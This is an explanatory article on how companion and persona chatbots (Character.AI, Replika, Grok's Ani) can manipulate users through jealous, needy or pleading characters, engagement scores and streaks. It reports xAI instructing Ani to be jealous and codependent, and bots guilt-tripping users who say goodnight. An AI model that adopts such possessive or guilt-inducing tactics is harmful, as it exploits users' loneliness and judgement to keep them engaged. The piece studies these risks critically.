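# Manipulation risks in companion and persona chatbot builders

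## What are companion and persona bot builders, and when does influence become manipulation?

A companion bot is a chatbot designed to maintain a personal relationship with its user. A persona bot plays a defined character, such as a detective, a film star or a strict piano teacher, whether or not the user wants companionship. Bot builders are platforms and tools that let people without programming skills set up either kind. The creator fills in a name, a greeting, a description and other settings (together, the character definition), and a large language model plays the part. Many characters are friends, lovers or confidants, and some have traits, such as jealousy or neediness, that directly affect the user's feelings. Ordinary people and the companies that host their characters can therefore influence strangers privately over months, and regulators and researchers have begun to ask when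 that influence does harm.

### The products and the parties

Replika, Nomi and Kindroid centre on a companion that the user sets up for private conversation. The user chooses its name, appearance and personality, and comes back to the same companion day after day.

Character.AI, Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie offer public libraries of characters, most of which other users wrote. In *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reported that people on Character.AI can talk to versions of Harry Potter, Elon Musk and figures from anime and history, or create a character by giving it a personality, a background and a way of speaking. The platform also has children's cartoon characters and characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI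 Bankruptcy* (2026). Conversations with a single character, Raiden Shogun from a video game, contain hundreds of millions of messages, according to 刘.

General-purpose assistants have persona tools too. According to *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, Meta can place AI characters inside Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, and OpenAI lets users make customised versions of ChatGPT.

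The type of product determines how a character reaches its users, but not whether the character is a companion. One person may use a character from a public library to practise French verbs, while another treats a customised assistant as their closest friend. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) distinguish companions from tools by their purpose. A companion is meant to form a bond with a specific user by building up a history with them, so it has to remember that user. A tool may also remember its users, but it doesn't need to, and doing so doesn't make it a companion.

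Common Sense Media's *Character.AI*, a risk assessment by an American non-profit that reviews media for families, describes the company as an equally important "third actor" in conversations that can seem to the user to involve only the user and the character. The assessment says the company has a profit motive for bringing the user back. Counting only people and firms, there are four parties. The creator writes the character definition. The user talks to the character. The platform hosts it, usually adds hidden instructions of its own (the platform prompt) and collects the money. The model maker trains the base model, the language model that plays every character on the platform.

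One party can fill more than one of these roles. On Replika or Nomi, the user is normally also the creator. In a public library of bots, the two are usually strangers, and the user may know only the creator's username. A platform can also make its own models, as MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, does. Character.AI once did too but later stopped, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. A user may therefore be reading the output of a model that one party trained and that follows instructions from both the platform and the creator.

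The platform's interest in all this comes partly from how it makes money. Character.AI's advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026, close to half of that month's income, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Advertisers pay for attention, so long conversations bring in money, but they also add to the platform's costs because every reply uses computing power. The company was still losing $8–9 million a month. Longer conversations therefore don't always increase profit, but a business that depends on advertisements and subscriptions needs its users to return.

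### How many people use them

Good counts of companion bot users are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, gives only the services' own figures, with some reporting tens of millions of active users.

Character.AI has published or filed conflicting figures on its audience. Its owner announced a court-supervised bankruptcy sale in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) and kept the platform running in the meantime. The newest figures come from a declaration that the chief executive swore for that case on October 13, 2026, which reports about 12 million monthly active users worldwide, spending an average of about 120 minutes a day on the platform. The oath lends these figures some credibility, but a company seeking a buyer has reason to show its audience at its best, and the executive also works for the firm's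 proposed financial adviser. Rijo also noticed that the executive refers elsewhere in the declaration to "tens of millions" of users, and does not state whether the company took its measurements before or after it shut under-18s out of open-ended chat, which it began doing in October 2025. A separate filing, which Rijo (2026) covered in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, gives roughly 163 million current and past users, including people who left long ago.

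An older figure of 20 million monthly users still circulates, though PYMNTS dates it to February 2025, well before the restrictions on minors. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) cited "over 20 million" in a January 2026 complaint against Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) notes that the number came from a third-party statistics site. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of attorneys general used the figure again in October, alongside a count of more than 21.6 million US accounts that they trace to the company's own records.

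The figures for time spent have the same weakness. Karandeep Anand, a previous chief executive, gave an average of 80 minutes a day in The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* and 75 minutes in 刘's account. The sworn declaration gives 120 minutes, with wide variation in usage, so a fairly small group of very heavy users could be raising the average.

The only user figure for Talkie is a company-wide total. 财经网's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026), a Chinese financial site's reprint of company publicity, reports that MiniMax had served more than 300 million individual users by August 2026. That total covers all of MiniMax's products since their launch, so it doesn't show how many people talk to Talkie characters in a month. Overall, the figures suggest that Character.AI alone has had somewhere between ten and twenty million regular users in the past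 two years, but the size of the whole market is uncertain.

### Persuasion, fiction and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Suppose a user has told a bot that they want more sleep. If the bot reminds them of this at two in the morning, that is persuasion, because the user gets a reason they can weigh and reject. If the bot makes them feel cruel for going to bed, that is manipulation, because it gives them no reason that bears on sleep. The definition does not require intent, which matters because a language model can produce a line that neither the creator nor the platform had in mind. It also does not require a bad outcome, since guilt can push people into decisions that happen to suit them.

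A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards what serves the operator at the users' expense. Leibo and colleagues define it similarly, as an interface that exploits psychological biases to steer people into detrimental actions they would not otherwise take. A single guilt-tripping reply that the model produces by chance may be manipulative without being a dark pattern. It becomes one if the operator designs the product to produce such replies, or finds that they keep people online and does not remove them.

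Leibo and colleagues argue that companionship becomes a dark pattern when designers exploit a user's sense of obligation to a bot. Long-term memory for birthdays and relatives' names makes the exchange feel reciprocal. A stable personality lets the user treat the system as a particular individual, and apparent human limits, such as a need to "rest", prompt the user to care for it. A user who responds to these signals as they would to a person may come to feel that they owe the bot something. Lonely people, they argue, are more susceptible to this. The paper is conceptual, and its evidence covers only individual steps, such as a two-month study in which children found companion robots more engaging when the robots had persistent memory. No study in it tests the whole sequence from memory to exploitation.

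None of these features is manipulative by itself. Someone who wants a companion is asking for memory and a steady character. If they want a bond with a bot, know what the bot is and enjoy the bond, nobody has bypassed their judgement.

Fiction needs similar care. Suppose a user picks a story of court intrigue with a scheming chancellor to play against. The chancellor flatters the user's knight, lies to him and turns him against his brother. This manipulation targets a fictional character, and the user recognizes it and chose it. It becomes manipulation of the user if the chancellor's lines begin to influence choices the user makes outside the story, such as whether to log off, pay for another month or confide a real secret. The line "You would be nothing without me" can be used in either way, so a list of forbidden phrases would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

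Suppose someone writes a partner for themselves and puts "jealous" in the description. When they mention dinner with a friend, the partner sulks. If the dinner is part of the role-play, or the sulking just makes the chat more entertaining, it is hard to object, because the user created the character and explicitly asked for jealousy. But if the dinner is real and the user cancels it out of guilt to make the sulking stop, the influence was manipulative, even though the user wrote the word that set it off. People are free to arrange pressure on themselves, as smokers do when they ask a friend to nag them, but the smoker wants the nagging to succeed, while few people who write a jealous partner want to see less of their friends.

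A stranger's bot that pleads is an easier case. It is listed in the library as a friendly classmate, and when the user says goodnight, it begs them to stay because it will be all alone. The user chose friendliness, but the plea exploits the duty not to abandon someone, and there is no good reason to think the bot will spend the night lonely. A human friend who asks someone to stay will usually miss them, so the request gives the listener true information to weigh, which the bot's plea does not. The plea is manipulative whether the creator wrote it into the example dialogue, the base model improvised it from the word "friendly", or the platform prompt called for it.

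### Consent to a character

Knowing that a bot is a machine, and agreeing to talk to it anyway, may protect users less than defenders of these products might suggest. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review work on anthropomorphism, the tendency to project human qualities onto things that are not human. They argue that fluent, responsive language can give an impression of a mind behind the words, and that knowing the words come from a machine may not be enough to stop people from responding as though the mind were there. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in things like clouds. The related ELIZA effect is named after an early chatbot whose users read understanding into its superficial replies. The article is a conceptual review, so it does not show how often users respond this way despite knowing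 better. But it does give reason to doubt that users are safe from manipulation just because they know they are talking to a bot.

Consent is also limited in scope. An actor who agrees to a stage fight agrees to rehearsed blows, not a real punch. Users of a public character library agree to something much vaguer. They see a name, a picture, a greeting and perhaps a line of description. They often cannot read the rest of the character definition, and the platform prompt is usually hidden. Even the full text of both would not determine what the model will produce in the sixth week. A user who chooses a possessive vampire consents to possessive talk within the story, but hardly to tactics they could not foresee, especially those that work only while unnoticed.

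Some tactics undermine the user's agreement to take part in a fiction. Common Sense Media warns that Character.AI's characters may claim to be "real" despite the platform's disclaimers. Kentucky alleges that some labelled themselves psychologists or therapists and gave minors mental health advice without any professional degree, though Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the complaint. Users who believe such claims have not consented to a fiction, because they no longer think they are in one, and children's agreement was weak to begin with.

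Users' consent covers the most when they write the character themselves, because they can read their own description and later delete a word like "jealous". But they may have written that word in a calm moment, and the model acts on it at moments they did not choose. They also left the model to determine how the character shows jealousy.

### Dependence, heavy use and attachment

Emotional dependence is continued reliance on a bot to meet emotional needs, when the user finds that reliance hard to reduce or it displaces other support. The 120 minutes a day in Character.AI's declaration measure only use. Someone who spends those two hours on a fantasy saga with six characters, and doesn't mind skipping a week on holiday, is a heavy user but not dependent. Attachment, which is a felt bond, is also distinct from dependence. A user can be fond of a companion and grieve its loss while still taking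 their troubles to a sister or a therapist. Someone who uses a bot for only ten minutes a night may be dependent if they have tried to stop and failed, or if the bot has replaced the people they used to confide in.

Displacement is hard to judge in people who had nobody to talk to before they used the bot. At first the bot displaces nothing for them, and it may help. Bengio and colleagues list relief from loneliness and depression among the potential uses of companions, and emotional dependence among the suggested risks. The harm would appear later, if such a person passed up chances for human company, and only studies that follow users for a long time could detect it. Leibo and colleagues noted in 2025 that no rigorous long-term studies of AI companionship existed.

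Dependence does not prove manipulation, since a user could come to confide only in a companion that is completely honest. A bot can also manipulate someone without making them dependent, for example by pleading with a user who never opens the app again after the first evening.

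## How does a written description become a character with emotional pull?

A creator on Character.AI has to fill in only a name and a greeting to make a character public. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 5.8 million characters collected from the site between April and August 2025, records the whole creation form. The name is limited to 20 letters. The greeting, which is the bot's opening message, can run to 4,096, enough for a whole scene. The sample text in the empty greeting box is a short suspense scene in which a neighbour knocks, says his power is out and won't leave.

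The other text boxes are optional. A tagline of up to 50 letters helps people find the bot, and a description of up to 500 introduces it. A box labelled "definition", which is only one part of the full character definition, holds up to 32,000 letters, enough for several thousand words of backstory and instructions on how to talk and act. The creator can keep the text in this box private, and can also add a picture, a voice and up to five tags. Bots are public by default, so someone who writes a jealous partner for their own use publishes it unless they change the visibility to private or unlisted.

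Kieserman and colleagues tested which boxes reach the base model. They made 40 copies of one character, wrote its age in only one box of each copy (tagline, description, greeting or definition), and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer, so all four boxes feed the model. Storychat, by contrast, tells its creators that the short and long bios, which users can read before starting a chat, are for human readers and don't affect the AI's performance. On Storychat, the description has the biggest effect, and the first message also serves as an example of the character's voice.

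### How the text becomes a reply

A language model keeps no record of the character between messages, so the platform's software has to supply the character again each time the user writes. A typical input contains the platform prompt, the character definition, stored facts about the user, the recent conversation and the new message, in that order. Companies vary the order and wording. The base model then continues this text with the character's next line.

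Before sending the input, the software fills in blanks. SillyTavern, a program that people install on their own computers to chat with characters, replaces a placeholder with the user's name. Creators on Character.AI use the same device. Kieserman and colleagues quote one definition that describes a man who is "fiercely protective and possessive" of his girlfriend, with the placeholder where her name should be, so each user who opens the chat is named as the girlfriend.

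Some text enters the input only under certain conditions. Storychat has a "lorebook", a set of entries that the software inserts when a keyword comes up. An entry about a character's dead brother could stay out of the conversation until the user mentions a funeral. Some builders also accept short scripts that check the latest message, or count the messages so far, and add words to the character's personality description. A creator could use one to make a companion turn clingy only after the two-hundredth message, when the user has already formed an impression of it.

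A character's memory, like its description, is text given to the model. According to a Welsh government guide for families, Character.AI characters retain information from recent chats, and users can choose facts for them to keep permanently. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a companion platform for research and gave it a common type of memory, in which software searches saved material for passages related to the new message and adds them to the input. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long relationship the oldest messages drop out unless the software has saved them, but the character definition is normally included every time. If a user asks a character in the first week to stop sulking, that request may disappear while the word "moody" stays in the description.

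Results from the same platform suggest that a description, a memory and an ordinary model are enough to create a convincing character. Deng and colleagues took the names, descriptions and opening lines of 500 popular Character.AI characters, had one general-purpose model (GPT-5) write backstories and typical scenes for them, and used another (GPT-4.1) to play them. After a week, 93 of 102 participants, all of whom had used such bots before, rated the experience at least as good as they had expected. The figure comes from one open-ended question to paid participants, so it is only rough evidence that the characters matched commercial ones.

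### A possessive trait at bedtime

Suppose a character called Wren runs a second-hand bookshop, teases gently and likes hearing about the user's day. A second copy of Wren has the same definition plus one sentence: "Wren is possessive of the user." At eleven at night, a user sends both copies the same message, saying that she is going to bed and will be out tomorrow with her friend Priya.

The first Wren might wish the user goodnight and ask to hear whether Priya liked the novel. The second might answer, "Priya again? I thought tomorrow was ours," and then, when the user repeats that she is tired, "Fine. Go." The creator wrote nothing about bedtime or friends, so the base model filled in the reaction from its training data, which contains many stories in which possessive people resent both.

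Suppose the user apologises and stays another ten minutes. Her apology is now part of the recent conversation, and the software may save the quarrel as a memory. The next night's input then contains both the word "possessive" and an example of Wren sulking and the user giving in, which makes a similar scene more likely. Even if the creator then deletes the word, the quarrel remains in the input.

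Writing "Wren is not possessive" might not help either. Replika advises users to write "Catrina is friendly" instead of "Catrina is not unfriendly" because, it says, AI systems interpret negatives badly. The advice is about Replika's own system, and other models may handle negatives better.

### Prompted characters and trained ones

Wren exists only as text in a prompt. Developers can also build a character by further training the model itself, either on example conversations or by rewarding replies that fit the role. Deng and colleagues say this method makes the model more faithful to the role. But it needs a lot of data and computing power, which makes it impractical for a platform where users create millions of characters.

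Companies can train a base model for a certain kind of conversation and then use prompts to specify the individual character. Former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described such training to the Washington Post (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*). One said that a team regularly trained Grok, the company's model, on sexually explicit conversations. TechCentral.ie (2025), citing internal documents described by Business Insider, reported that Meta had worked on training its custom chatbots to start conversations, in a project meant to keep users coming back. The training guidelines include a film-loving persona that messages people to ask about their favourite new soundtracks.

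The difference matters most to someone who wants a behaviour to stop. A creator can delete a trait from a definition, but neither creator nor user can delete a behaviour that the base model learned in training. Feedback complicates this, because Replika tells users that its companions adapt to their votes and reactions but doesn't explain whether this changes the model or only the stored text. It also acknowledges that a companion may seem different after an update, and suggests that users keep chatting and reacting to remedy this. Researchers can also push a model towards a trait with a steering vector, which alters the model's internal activity while it generates a reply.

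### Settings that act on the user's feelings

A free-text box lets a creator try any emotional tactic they can describe. Internet Matters' *What is Character AI?*, a guide from a British online-safety charity, explains that a character whose creator calls it depressed will answer accordingly. Some platforms advise creators on how to write emotional behavior. Caveduck's *Character Creation Comprehensive Guide* recommends scripting a character's emotional reactions, such as lowering its voice and avoiding eye contact when sad. It also suggests giving a character emotional barriers if the creator wants it to be difficult to approach. These barriers give the user something to overcome, and it can feel like a reward when a guarded character eventually confides in them.

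Menus offer less freedom than written descriptions. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists friend, romantic partner, sibling and mentor, each of which sets the tone of the chat. *Nomi.AI*, by Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, describes a similar menu, along with key traits such as affectionate, confident, flirty and shy. Nomi users can build on these traits later but can't change them, so a person who regrets choosing one has less control than a Character.AI creator, who can delete a trait from the description. General assistants have milder versions. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains how to adjust warmth and enthusiasm, which work alongside a chosen personality, the user's own instructions and saved memories.

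An operator that writes every option on a menu knows what it is offering, but it cannot know this about millions of free-text definitions. With a menu, though, the user may know less. Replika's *How do Traits and Interests work* says that buying the "Sassy" trait with the app's currency will make the chatbot's attitude sassier, but the buyer can't see what instruction the purchase adds, if any.

Other features respond to what the user does. A Replika companion's mood depends on what its user says, how often they talk and how many gifts or coins they give it, according to eSafety. Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?* explains that users earn experience points by chatting, with no daily limit. They also get a reward for opening the app each day and a special surprise on the seventh day in a row, and can spend their coins on changes to the companion's personality, according to Replika's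 *Gems and Coins*. The operator designed the display of a low mood, but a fond user may see a friend who needs company, and the app sells the gifts that raise that mood.

Grok's companions have scores too. Euronews (2025) described an "affection system" in which a user's choices affect whether Ani, an anime-style girlfriend, blushes or sends a heart. But that description came from Grok itself, which is a poor authority on its own design. Conger's 2025 New York Times report, *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, offers better evidence. Conger found online guides describing points for long conversations and for sharing hopes and dreams, and reported that higher levels unlock more explicit content. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) also found relationship levels, and "streaks" that unlock clothing for the character.

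A character's words are more affecting when spoken aloud. Character.AI users can upload a 10–15 second audio clip and give a character that voice, according to Internet Matters. Nomi advertises that a companion's tone and emphasis vary as its "emotions" change.

Companions can also message users first. Kindroid promises a companion that can "even reach out first", and Replika promises one that checks in when the app is closed. eSafety notes that Nomi users have to turn such messages on. This makes consent clearer than when notifications arrive unasked.

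The main emotional levers are these, each with an invented line to show how it might sound:

| Emotional lever | Who or what supplies it | Invented line |
|---|---|---|
| Jealousy | Creator's trait or backstory | "Who were you with?" |
| Neediness | Creator's trait or greeting | "It's so quiet here without you." |
| Flattery | Creator's trait, or a warmth setting | "Nobody else understands me like you." |
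| Emotional distance | Creator's scripted barrier | "I don't usually tell people this." |
| Mood that depends on attention or gifts | Operator's scoring system | "You came back! I feel better already." |
| Levels and streaks | Operator's scoring system | "One more day and we reach level ten." |
| Memory | Stored facts about the user | "How did your mother's operation go?" |
| Voice | Chosen or uploaded voice | A sigh, then "Goodnight." |
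| Unprompted contact | Operator's design or a user setting | "Something today reminded me of you." |

Creators control the first four levers on a free-text platform. They have little say over scores and notifications, which the operator designs and applies to every character.

### What xAI wrote for Ani

Ani is a useful case because xAI both created the character and ran the platform, and because the character's instructions became public. xAI launched Ani in July 2025. In August, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and other personas, including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The OECD lists the exposure in a public register of AI incidents as *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025).

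Siddiqui and colleagues later obtained source code from the website and verified it. The code showed that xAI had instructed Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and to shout expletives when jealous. xAI instructed its other companions to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and to ask a fun question or tell a random story whenever the conversation stalled. Two people told the journalists that Musk was meanwhile championing a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking with the chatbot. xAI did not respond to the journalists' questions.

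Outsiders usually have to infer a platform's intentions from what its bots do, but here xAI's own words show that the jealousy was deliberate. They don't show that xAI chose jealousy to increase the time users spent, since jealous lovers are common in fiction, but the instructions to the other companions make that explanation hard to dismiss.

*xAI Ani System Prompt*, a longer text reposted unofficially, shows the lines about adoration and jealousy in context. It begins with a small-town childhood and a dog named Dominus, then puts Ani in a "codependent" relationship with the user, under a heading that tells the model not to mention this unless asked. It also lists details of the moment, such as Ani's dress and whether music is playing, and general rules for a voice assistant. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted the word "codependent" from Ani's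 instructions in the week of the launch, which supports the repost, though both could come from the same leak.

Conger spoke to a user, Carlos, who had told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. He said she "went berserk", swore at him and expressed jealousy, much as xAI's instructions required. He eventually deleted the chat history, which in effect erased her memory of him. This is one person's recollection, but in tests between November 2025 and January 2026, Common Sense Media also found possessive companions that compared themselves with users' real friends.

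### Which instruction wins

The reposted Ani prompt is full of contradictions. The user is both someone Ani has just met and her partner in a committed relationship. When someone is rude, she should turn cold and distant but also shout expletives. The prompt doesn't rank these instructions, so her behavior can differ from one reply to the next.

Kieserman and colleagues saw similar unpredictability in a second test on Character.AI, in which they made 50 more copies of their character with different ages in different boxes. Some boxes seemed to take priority over others, but not consistently, and the more ages the researchers entered, the more often the bot gave one that was in none of the boxes. Age is an easy fact to check, and they tried only a few combinations, so the result may not carry over to personality. Still, a creator who writes "gentle" in the description and "controlling" in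 the definition has little reason to expect the bot to follow the gentler word.

Model makers generally train their models to resolve conflicts by putting safety rules first, the operator's instructions second and the user's requests third. A character definition doesn't fit neatly into this order. An ordinary user wrote it, but the platform often places it next to its own instructions, so the model may give a stranger's words something like the operator's authority.

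A core design principle for Deng and colleagues is that staying in character must never override the user's safety. Training makes a model more likely to put safety first but doesn't guarantee it, because the rules and the character still compete within a single input. This seems to be harder in long conversations. Common Sense Media tested Good Rudi, the red panda that Grok offers to teenagers, and found that in long chats it began to reply in the adult companions' voices and with sexual content.

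Controls outside the model are firmer because no wording in a character's definition can undo them. For example, software can block a reply before it reaches the user or close open-ended chat to an account. But such controls work only on what they detect. Character.AI screens new definitions for slurs and profanity, and Kieserman and colleagues found even that screening inconsistent.

Jealousy rarely runs into any of these obstacles. Wren's "Fine. Go." contains no forbidden word, describes no crime and puts nobody in obvious danger. Unless the platform has a rule against guilt-tripping people who say goodnight, nothing stops the character from acting possessive. In Ani's case, the operator itself instructed the character to be jealous.

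### Characters that leave the platform

A prompted character is only text, so its creator can copy it from one service to another. Hobbyists exchange characters as "cards", small files that hold the name, greeting, description and sample dialogue, and open them in programs such as SillyTavern. Even if the creator has hidden the longest part of the text, a stranger can copy whatever the platform displays and reconstruct the rest.

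A card moved off its old platform loses that platform's prompt, filters and age checks, along with the moderators who could remove the character. A SillyTavern card can also include its own replacement for the main prompt, the general instruction that would otherwise frame the conversation. The creator's text then takes the place of the operator's rules that would apply on a hosted platform.

The remaining protection depends on which model the user connects. If SillyTavern sends the input to a company's model over the internet, that company's safety training still applies, and the company can block requests or close the account. If anyone can download the model's weights, the user can run everything on their own computer. No company then receives the conversation, so none can notice that the user is in trouble. The model may still refuse some requests because of its original training, but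 users can pick a version that someone has retrained to refuse less.

Self-hosting also frees users from some of the pressures described above. They can read every instruction their companion receives and edit its memories. Nobody sells them gems or tracks their active time, and they get no notifications unless they set them up. For an adult who wrote the character and understands the software, this may well be better than a commercial app. But a teenager who downloads a stranger's card gets the same freedom without an age check, and the downloaded copy keeps working even if Character.AI deletes the original after a complaint.

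## What traits do creators give their characters, and why?

Creators on Character.AI write romance more than anything else. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,468 of the 5,761,412 character definitions they had collected, and more than half of those they read set up an intimate relationship with the user or hinted at a future one. The character is usually a man. He is often richer, stronger or more senior than the user, and in a sizeable minority of definitions he is possessive or violent.

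### Popular characters and ordinary ones

The researchers drew two samples of English-language characters. The popular sample combined the 1,000 characters with the most interactions (messages exchanged with all users) and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, leaving 1,468 after duplicates were removed. The random sample contained 1,000 characters from the whole collection. The median popular character had 28.8 million interactions, compared with 796 for the median random character.

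| What the definition sets up | Popular sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| Relationship unclear | 32% | 43% |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The darker traits overlap, so a possessive mafia boss who employs the user counts under power, attachment and violence. The labels are also broad. "Intimate" covers relationships ranging from a wife to a secret crush, and a power imbalance can rest on money, status or physical strength, as with a chief executive and his assistant. "Violence" covers characters who slap the user, but also those who would kill to protect the user or who are serial killers. The 22% is therefore not the share of popular characters who abuse the user. "Unhealthy attachment", meaning controlling or coercive behaviour,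 is the label closest to the emotional levers described above. Coders usually recognised it from words such as "jealous", "obsessive" or "possessive".

Each of the darker traits is 1.6 to 2 times as common in the popular sample, and with samples this large the gaps are very unlikely to be chance. At the least, these traits don't drive users away. The popular sample is also closer to what users encounter, because a small part of the library gets most of the traffic. Lee and Joseph (2025) found in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* that 1.6% of a separate collection of about three million characters accounted for over 80% of all interactions.

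A character's popularity is weak evidence that users came for the jealousy. Interaction counts measure messages, not people, so a few devoted users can raise a character's count substantially, and older characters have had more time to accumulate messages. A famous anime villain draws fans whether or not his definition makes him possessive. The traits may also be common in settings that are popular for other reasons. Schools appear in 20% of the popular definitions compared with 14% of the random ones, and organised crime in 8% compared with 3%. To separate these explanations, someone would have to offer users the same character with and without the trait.

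The random sample is the better guide to what creators write. If 9% of all characters in the collection had an unhealthy attachment, that would be about half a million, though most would have had few conversations.

### The part the user plays

A greeting often gives the user a role, such as a new student, a kidnap victim or the boss's assistant, before they have typed anything. Lee and Joseph studied 2,135,118 English greetings, collected between July 2024 and January 2025, and asked how the user's role compared with the others in the scene. Two graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the study each judged 300 greetings. They rated the user as less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%. They rated the user as more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%. The remaining answers were "about the same" or "unclear".

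An automated comparison of the words used for the user and for the other characters gave the same result. Greetings were more likely to describe the user as "alone", "a new student" or "pregnant", and the other characters as "rude", "cold" or a bully.

Lee and Joseph worry that this subtly reinforces gender roles, and they suggest research on the mental health of women who talk to more powerful male characters. The power imbalance also matters for manipulation. A user playing a captive or a junior employee is supposed to give way, so when the character tells them to stay, the reply that fits the scene also keeps them online.

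Many greetings are milder than this. Lee and Joseph found that the most popular romantic theme was the shy school crush, and another was the boyfriend who would rather play video games than talk. They judged most of the site to be fairly benign fan fiction. Software sorted the greetings into themes, and human readers agreed with its choices 69% of the time, so the ranking of themes is more reliable than any theme's exact share.

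### Why people write them

Many of the characters' dark traits come from romance novels. Kieserman and colleagues note that mafia lovers are an established trope in the genre, and that bestselling fantasy romances retell old stories of women who fall in love with their captors. Some character definitions follow this plot closely. In one, a man is abusive and hates the user, who then finds a way to make him love her. The user enters the story expecting to overcome his cruelty.

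Fan fiction accounts for many more. Kieserman and colleagues found characters from existing franchises in 39% of the popular definitions and 57% of the random ones. Lee and Joseph's estimates range from 25.5% to 53.8% of greetings, depending on how strict a match they required. In these cases the creator may not have chosen the dark trait. Sukuna, one of the most used characters on the site, is a murderous villain in the original manga, so writing him as gentle would be inaccurate.

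Many of these creators were children. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service, in the year before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. Of 2,110 members who gave an age under 18, 59% had created at least one character. The figure is probably lower among teenagers on the site in general, since these were keen users who had joined a fan community.

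The teenagers' posts show why someone might want an unpleasant character. Several wrote "angst" bots to have a good cry, and some used them to work off anger. One had made a toxic childhood best friend, "crazy manipulative and makes u feel bad". A 15-year-old's favourite was Alice the Bully, whom they saw as an opponent to beat and had discovered through a video of someone putting her in her place.

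Other people use characters to rehearse situations that frighten them. One anonymous Reddit user, who could be an adult or a teenager, described replaying scenes that had set off mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt and they could practise responding better. A 14-year-old on Discord created three fake friends who leave the user out. Lee and Joseph found greetings in which the user comes out as transgender, or has an autistic meltdown and is comforted by a partner. Some rehearsals only work if the character behaves badly.

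Comfort is a common motive too. Teenagers on Discord had favourite characters for period pain, exam nerves and moving house. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), emotional support was the main reason teenagers gave for starting to use Character.AI, and some had made a bot to stand in for a missing parent. These teenagers felt they had come to rely on it too much, so their accounts can't show how often comfort-seeking goes wrong. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 discussions from the site's main Reddit forum and listed social fulfilment and immersion in a fandom among five motives.

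Sexual exploration is another reason. Some Reddit users wanted to try fetishes or unequal relationships in private, with no partner to judge them. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote people who used bots for interests they thought others would condemn. One of them felt guilty and sick afterwards and removed the app.

Creators may also want an audience. The ten most followed creators in Lee and Joseph's collection each had between 135,000 and 350,000 followers and had made between 100 and 700 characters. Some greetings invited requests for new bots instead of setting a scene. Creators who write for a following have reason to repeat what was popular before, which could make the possessive boyfriend more common than their own tastes would. None of these studies tested this.

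### Characters meant to do harm

A small number of creators make characters that portray sexualised minors or violent extremists, or that promote eating disorders or self-harm. Graphika, a company that maps online communities, searched five character platforms for such bots for its 2025 report *Character Flaws*. It found more than 10,000 characters portraying sexualised minors, nearly all on a single site for sharing character cards. It found no more than 50 extremist characters on any platform, among tens or hundreds of thousands of bots. Graphika searched for telltale words, so it would have missed well-disguised characters.

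Different kinds of creators make these bots. Online networks devoted to eating disorders and self-harm existed long before these platforms and were early users of bot builders. Some of their characters praise the user for not eating, while others play a friend with the same illness. Members of these networks often say they joined to feel less alone, and Graphika suggests that the bots meet the same need. True-crime fans create characters who are killers for romantic role-play. People who make sexual characters that break platform rules trade techniques on forums, and they disagree with one another about characters who appear to be minors. Extremist bots seem to be made mostly by individuals.

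An anorexia "coach" differs from Alice the Bully because it deals with what the user actually eats, even if it is called a character. Some users build the coach themselves and ask for the pressure, but their illness shapes that request.

### The case for treating dark traits as genre

Outside that group, there is a serious objection to counting jealous or violent characters as a manipulation risk. A reader who picks up a thriller isn't manipulated by the murderer. Stories need conflict, and *Wuthering Heights* would be a poor book without Heathcliff's jealousy and cruelty. Someone who opens a chat with a "possessive mafia boss" knows what kind of character to expect, and has more control than a reader, since they can change the subject, rewrite the scene or leave. Ma and colleagues describe such users as both performers and directors.

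User complaints support this. Teenagers on Discord were annoyed when villains turned nice, and one asked the company to "please make villain bots actually evil". Kieserman and colleagues found far more frustration on Reddit about too little sexual content than about too much. Blake and colleagues argue that adults misread this kind of play, and that filters based only on words can't distinguish a teenager enjoying a sad story from one in trouble. Heavy restriction may also lead users to move to platforms with fewer rules.

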